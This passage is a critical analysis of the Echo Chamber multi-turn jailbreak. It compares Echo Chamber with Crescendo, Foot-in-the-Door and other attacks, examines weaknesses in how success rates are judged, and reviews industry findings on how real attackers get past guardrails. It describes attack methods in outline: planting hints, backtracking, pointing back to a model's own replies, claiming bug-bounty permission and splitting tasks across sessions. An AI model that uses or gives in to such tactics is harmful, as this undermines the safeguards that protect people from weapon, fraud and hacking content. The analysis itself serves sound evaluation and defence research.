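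Echo Chamber's lead over Crescendo is 16.4 percentage points. If the runs are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 7.4 points (√(0.45 × 0.55/80 + 0.286 × 0.714/84)). This gives a rough 95% confidence interval of 2 to 31 points, so Echo Chamber was probably better on this test, but by an uncertain margin.

Even that interval is probably too narrow, because the runs all use the same 12 tasks. One task, designing a weapon for an assassination, accounts for half of Echo Chamber's 12 extra successes, because Echo Chamber succeeded on all seven models and Crescendo on only one. Treating the differences between the two attacks on each of the 12 tasks as the sample gives an interval from about −6 to 39 points, so a different selection of tasks could have put Crescendo level or slightly ahead.

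The results contradict Alobaid and colleagues' conclusion that Echo Chamber outperforms the other methods "across models, categories, and objectives". Crescendo did better on fraud, as they acknowledge earlier in the paper, succeeding in 14 of 21 runs against Echo Chamber's 10 of 20. Echo Chamber also showed no advantage on the two GPT-5 models, the newest in the test, where it succeeded in 4 of 23 runs and Crescendo in 5 of 24. Its percentage is higher on GPT-5 mini only because one of its runs is missing.

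### Who judged the replies

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the attacks, judged whether they had succeeded and was also one of the seven targets. This is risky because a judge model may count a vague reply as a success, particularly if the same model wrote the messages that led to it, and it may judge its own replies differently from those of other models. Echo Chamber's success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro was 45.5%, almost the same as its overall rate, so there is no obvious sign of bias. But with only 11 runs, a bias would have to be very large to be visible.

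As precautions, the researchers had a second judge model check each reply against written descriptions of success and failure, and they reviewed the highest-performing prompts manually. But they name only one judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the second judge was probably the same model and could have repeated the first one's mistakes. The manual review was more likely to catch false successes than missed ones, and they do not report how many verdicts it changed. Some of the criteria were also fairly generous. In the paper's example, a list of ingredients for a Molotov cocktail counted as a success, even without instructions.

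The choice of judge can greatly change the results. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five multi-turn jailbreaks on 159 harmful tasks, but did not include Echo Chamber. One of the five, Foot-in-the-Door, had a success rate of 86.8% on GPT-4o according to its own judge, but 17.6% when three judges had to agree. The rate for Crescendo, another of the five, fell less, from 74.2% to 64.8%.

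Zhang and colleagues found that success also depended on how many exchanges and retries were allowed. Another attack, ActorBreaker, succeeded on GPT-4o 64.8% of the time with up to 50 exchanges, but 30.8% of the time with at most ten and limited retries. Alobaid and colleagues judged all three attacks by the same procedure, which makes their comparison fairer than one between separately published rates. But they do not state the limit on turns, or whether Crescendo had the same number of retries as Echo Chamber.

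Crescendo may also have been at a disadvantage. In NeuralTrust's test, it succeeded in only 2 of 12 runs on GPT-4.1, far below the 74.2% that Zhang and colleagues measured on GPT-4o. Different models and tasks may explain the gap, but so could a weaker version of Crescendo or a tighter limit on its turns. The results are closer on GPT-5, where Zhang and colleagues measured 24.1% and NeuralTrust's rate across the two small GPT-5 models works out at 21%.

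### Why 90% and 45% are not comparable

The fall from above 90% in June to 45% in January does not show that the attack had weakened or that vendors had repaired their models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. They draw a parallel with medicine, where nobody would judge a new drug by comparing its two-year survival rate with an old drug's three-year rate.

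An attack success rate depends on what counts as success, which goals the attacker pursues and the conditions of the attack. All three changed between NeuralTrust's June 2025 test and its 2026 test. In June, any policy-violating content counted as success, while the 2026 judges looked for the specific content requested. The June categories included pornography and sexism, which were not categories in 2026. The June attempts used two prepared seeds, whereas in 2026 a language model wrote each attack as it went along.

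The targets changed too, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is the only model named in both tests. Echo Chamber did best against that model in 2026, succeeding in 8 of 11 runs (73%). That is close to the June 2025 average of at least 75%, but 11 runs are too few to show that the success rate stayed the same.

The 90% figure applied only to the four categories with the highest success rates, out of eight. Much of the 2026 test concerned hacking, fraud and identity theft, which NeuralTrust would mostly have counted as illegal activity in June, a category where it reported a rate above 40%. On that reading, the two tests' results are fairly close. They differ more on misinformation, where the rate was about 80% in June and 25% in 2026. Three of the five misinformation successes in 2026 were on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the choice of models may explain part of the difference.

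### Independent replication

Three searches of the preprint server arXiv found no replication of Echo Chamber by researchers outside NeuralTrust. Someone may have published one elsewhere, such as on a company blog. There is no major practical obstacle to replication, since NeuralTrust has released its tool and data, and 84 runs would take few resources to repeat.

Other firms have tested some of the same models with different attacks. NeuralTrust's GPT-5 page cites a benchmark of more than 1,000 attack scenarios by SPLX, which had also tested Grok 4. GPT-5 scored 11 out of 100 without a system prompt and 55 with a protective one. The attacks included simple tricks such as putting hyphens between letters, so the low scores suggest weaknesses in GPT-5 but do not confirm Echo Chamber's success rate.

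The newest models in NeuralTrust's published tests date from August 2025, but Cisco has tested newer ones. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 24.7% of the time on GPT-5.4, compared with 2.7% for single-turn attacks, and 73.4% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 18.1%. On some other models, single-turn attacks succeeded more often. These totals combine several attack strategies whose success rates differed widely, so they cannot be used as Echo Chamber's success rate.

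## How it compares with other multi-turn jailbreaks

Echo Chamber most closely resembles Crescendo, which NeuralTrust used as a finishing step against Grok 4 and as a baseline in its 2026 paper. Microsoft researchers introduced Crescendo in April 2024, 14 months before NeuralTrust's announcement, and USENIX Security 2025 accepted their paper. Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door, which came between the two, also share parts of Echo Chamber's method.

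### Earlier attacks

A Crescendo attacker starts with a general question related to the forbidden subject, then builds on the model's replies to move gradually closer to the goal. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) attributes Crescendo's success to models' tendency to follow patterns and attend to recent text, especially text they wrote themselves, and compares the technique to the foot-in-the-door effect. NeuralTrust later explained Echo Chamber in much the same way.

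One Crescendo experiment tested how much referring to the model's own text matters. It tried to get Llama-2 70B, an older open model, to write a paragraph containing a swear word. After two harmless turns, a request that only pointed back to the word succeeded about 99.9% of the time. When the request identified the word again, the rate fell below 1%. This is one mild task on one model, but it shows that Crescendo already depended on pointing back to earlier text.

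The Microsoft team also ran Crescendo by hand against seven models, with up to four attempts per task and frequent backtracking. Crescendo succeeded on 69 of 70 model-task combinations, although a Gemini filter caught the finished reply in two of them. NeuralTrust used the same procedure in its own manual test.

*Chain of Attack* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) appeared a month after Crescendo. In this method, software scores how close in meaning each reply is to the goal. Depending on the score, the attack moves on, rewrites its message or goes back a turn. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, it succeeded on 68% of 50 tasks with this feedback and 28% without it.

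*Foot-In-The-Door* (Weng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) followed in February 2025. In the attack it describes, a second language model writes a series of requests that runs from harmless to harmful. If the target refuses one, the attack withdraws it and either inserts a smaller step or gets the target to revise its previous reply. The average success rate across seven models was 94% on one set of 100 requests and 91% on another of 80. The researchers allowed three attempts per request and needed about 16 messages for each.

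Each of the three papers, like NeuralTrust's, found that its own attack did best overall, but the same attacks tend to do worse in other people's tests. Chain of Attack had a 22% success rate on GPT-4 when Russinovich and colleagues ran it, and averaged 28% on the larger of the two request sets in Weng and colleagues' tests. Foot-in-the-Door also did far worse under Zhang and colleagues' stricter judging. Different models and settings explain some of this, but researchers also know their own attack best and have more reason to tune it. Echo Chamber's lead over Crescendo should be treated with caution for the same reasons.

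### Human attackers

In August 2024, Li, Han and colleagues at Scale AI and Berkeley had experienced red-teamers attempt 240 harmful tasks by chatting with four specially defended versions of Llama-3-8B (*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*). The developers of these versions had reported single-digit success rates for automated single-message attacks. Up to three red-teamers tried each task independently, each for up to 30 minutes. Human reviewers and GPT-4o then checked the successes.

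The red-teamers succeeded on 70.4% of tasks against one defence whose developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks. Against the other three defences, their success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the pooled results of six automated attacks. About 92% of their successes took more than one turn.

The study used people instead of software and conversations instead of single messages, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the conversations. Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing the rates. They left out Crescendo, the obvious automated comparison, because its code was not yet public.

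### What is new in Echo Chamber

Alobaid and colleagues say Echo Chamber is new in how it introduces the forbidden subject. A Crescendo attacker asks questions that lead towards the goal, whereas an Echo Chamber attacker plants hints and relies on the model to complete them, so the harmful idea can appear in the model's output before the attacker has stated it. The researchers also contrast Echo Chamber with attacks that depend on "aggressive backtracking or explicit reframing".

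Other parts of their paper weaken the claim. They used backtracking in most of their manual attempts. They compare the choice of which passage to pursue with Chain of Attack, and the opening of their worked example with Foot-in-the-Door. They say Echo Chamber is distinctive because it exploits consistency bias, but attribute the same principle to Foot-in-the-Door. Disguising the subject is not new either, since they describe an earlier attack that replaces suspicious words with less detectable synonyms.

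NeuralTrust's comparison table lists eight attacks and features such as backtracking and gradual escalation. Echo Chamber shares most of these features with earlier attacks, and apparently all of them with Foot-in-the-Door. The table is meant to list the attacks in order of their first preprints, but it dates Crescendo to 2025 and places it after Foot-in-the-Door. Crescendo's preprint came out ten months before Foot-in-the-Door's, so the table makes Crescendo, Echo Chamber's main predecessor, look more recent than it was.

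Echo Chamber is a familiar kind of attack with a new opening. The opening may be effective, but NeuralTrust compared only complete attacks, which differ in several ways. A better test would replace Echo Chamber's hints with Crescendo's leading questions and keep everything else the same. If the success rate stayed near 45%, the hints would not explain Echo Chamber's lead.

### More turns or more tries

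Multi-turn attacks give the attacker many chances to get a lucky reply. In August 2025, a different group, also led by a researcher named Yang, argued that some of these attacks may work largely because of the repeated tries. Alobaid and colleagues cite this argument but do not test it.

The Crescendo paper shows how much repeating an attack can raise its chance of success. Russinovich and colleagues ran several attacks ten times on each of 50 tasks. On GPT-4, Crescendo succeeded in 56.2% of runs, but at least once on 98% of tasks. Many-shot jailbreaking, which packs about 100 examples of harmful answers into one message, succeeded in 37% of runs and at least once on 86% of tasks. Ten tries at many-shot jailbreaking would therefore have been more likely to succeed than a single Crescendo run.

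Crescendo still did better with the same number of runs, which suggests that sampling does not fully explain its advantage. But a Crescendo run could last ten rounds, with refused messages withdrawn and reworded, while a many-shot run consisted of one message.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also found signs that conversation itself helps an attack succeed. They attacked a model protected by circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful content. In earlier work, a range of single-turn attacks had an average success rate of only 3.8% against this defence, but Crescendo got past it. Each Crescendo run allowed up to ten turns and ten backtracks, and twenty independent tries with a 3.8% chance each would succeed at least once 54% of the time. That figure overstates the effect of repeated tries, because the early messages in a Crescendo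 conversation are preparation and not real attempts.

Echo Chamber has the same advantage. Besides backtracking, it has the model produce several possible continuations and pursues the most useful one, which is a form of repeated sampling within a single turn. NeuralTrust tried its single-message baseline, DAN, only once per task. On the three Gemini models, DAN succeeded in 8 of 36 tries (22%), compared with 59% for Echo Chamber. At that rate, four independent tries with DAN would succeed at least once 63% of the time, although in practice some tasks would keep failing. DAN never succeeded on the GPT models, so repeating it there would probably have helped much less.

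If repeated sampling explains most of Echo Chamber's success, the poisoned context matters less than NeuralTrust believes, and limiting retries would be a useful defence. Researchers could test this by allowing Echo Chamber, Crescendo and a good single-message attack the same number of replies from the target on each task, then comparing success rates as that number rises, using the same judge throughout.

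### Putting the conversation into one message

Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, also questioned whether jailbreaks need multiple turns. They took the 537 successful conversations from Li and colleagues' study and used fixed rules to combine the user's messages into one, leaving out the model's replies. They tested three formats for the combined message on four models and counted an attack as successful if the reply scored at least 0.25 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

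| Target model | Original conversation | Each format alone | Best of three formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |

The headline range, 70.6% to 95.9%, comes from the last column, where the single-message version gets three tries and the conversation gets one. On Llama-3-70B, each format alone did worse than the conversation, but taking the best result from the three tries did better. Taken separately, the formats beat the conversation in only 6 of 12 comparisons, once by 0.1 points. When only the maximum harmfulness score counted, they did worse in 10 of 12. The conversations were also at a disadvantage because people had written them against other models and could not adapt them to the new ones.

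Even so, a single message often worked almost as well as a whole conversation, which is surprising if these attacks depend on gradually wearing down a model. Spreading the request over several messages helped only somewhat against a separate filter. Llama Guard 3, which screens for harmful content, missed 66.1% of the original conversations and 56.6% to 58.5% of the single-message versions.

Echo Chamber may be harder to compress into a single prompt than most of these attacks. Ha and colleagues found that some tactics, such as those that build on a refusal, need a real exchange, and an Echo Chamber attacker chooses each follow-up after reading the model's reply. But if a single-prompt version worked equally well, a filter could check the whole attack at once, and "multi-turn" would describe only how the attacker delivered it.

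Researchers could test NeuralTrust's explanation by rerunning successful Echo Chamber conversations, once with the user's messages combined into one and once with the model's earlier replies replaced by neutral text. A large drop in the success rate in both cases would support the explanation. If the rate barely changed, the model's own words would not be what makes the attack succeed.

### Multi-turn robustness in 2025 and 2026

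Many models remain vulnerable to attacks spread over several turns of conversation. In November 2025, Cisco reported that multi-turn attacks on open-weight models were two to ten times as successful as single-turn ones, according to IT Brew's *Cisco shows LLMs get worn down by ‘multi-turn’ prompt attacks* (2025).

In Cisco's May 2026 report on 15 closed models, multi-turn success rates ranged from 7.9% on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.3% on Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning turned off. Against the five Claude models, single-turn attacks succeeded 2% to 4% of the time and multi-turn attacks 11% to 16%. Against all three Amazon models, multi-turn attacks succeeded less often than single-turn ones, by almost 35 points on Nova Lite. Extra tries at the same goal should not make an attacker less successful, so Cisco's two sets of attacks probably differed in difficulty. The gap between the two rates is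 therefore a poor measure of how much multiple turns help an attacker.

Cisco also compared five multi-turn strategies. Its version of Crescendo had the lowest overall success rate (20.0%) and role-play had the highest (29.9%). If that holds more generally, beating Crescendo is not a very demanding standard for a new attack.

The May report covers models without the filters that companies add to their products. In July 2026, Cisco's researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns and obtained information about biological weapons. Constantin (2026) reports this in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, citing The Wall Street Journal. The researchers steered the conversations gradually, as in Crescendo. The article's headline gives success rates of up to 88%, but this is probably not a rate for questions about biological weapons,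 because it matches Grok's overall score in the May report.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, has seen more progress. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), the institute's Xander Davies said his team needed about 10 minutes to jailbreak one model and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later. Even on a single model, the time varied from about 10 minutes for other harmful content to about five hours for biological misuse. The team had still jailbroken every model it tested. Davies credits the improvement mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, and much less to models becoming more capable.

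These findings are compatible with Cisco's. Davies's team looks for universal jailbreaks, which must keep producing accurate, harmful answers over many requests, while in other tests a conversation can count as a success after one bad reply. Davies acknowledges that his times are a rough measure, and they cover all kinds of jailbreak. But they suggest that Echo Chamber is usually demonstrated in areas where companies have invested less in protection.

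### What attackers do outside tests

Real attackers may not need anything as elaborate as Echo Chamber. In August 2026, Cisco's threat intelligence team, Talos, published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of prompt logs recovered from attackers' computers. The study reports no sophisticated encoding or other extensive evasion techniques. According to a passage quoted in IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, the attackers usually just claimed to have permission and the model complied.

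Convective's *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely*, a consultancy's account of the findings, reports that attackers commonly claimed their work was for a bug bounty. One model asked for proof, such as a link to the bounty programme. Another attacker was refused and switched to an uncensored model, which completed the task. Attackers who can switch to such a model have little reason to spend time on a jailbreak.

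Some attackers needed little expertise. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes a hacker whom Cisco judged to be a novice or intermediate developer. The hacker used an AI tool to scan 9,180 internet-connected computers, then collected source code and passwords or other credentials from 54 systems.

In *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, Mascellino (2026) emphasises splitting a task across several sessions, the tactic closest to a multi-turn jailbreak. As with Echo Chamber, no single request reveals the whole aim. But Echo Chamber depends on building up context within a conversation, while splitting a task spreads the pieces across separate contexts. A guardrail that audited each conversation in full could catch Echo Chamber and still miss a split task, unless it also linked sessions from the same account.

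The Talos logs concern hacking, often with coding tools, where users can plausibly claim to be doing authorised testing, such as for a bug bounty. That claim wouldn't justify a request for hate speech or misinformation, so the logs are a poor guide to how people seek such content.
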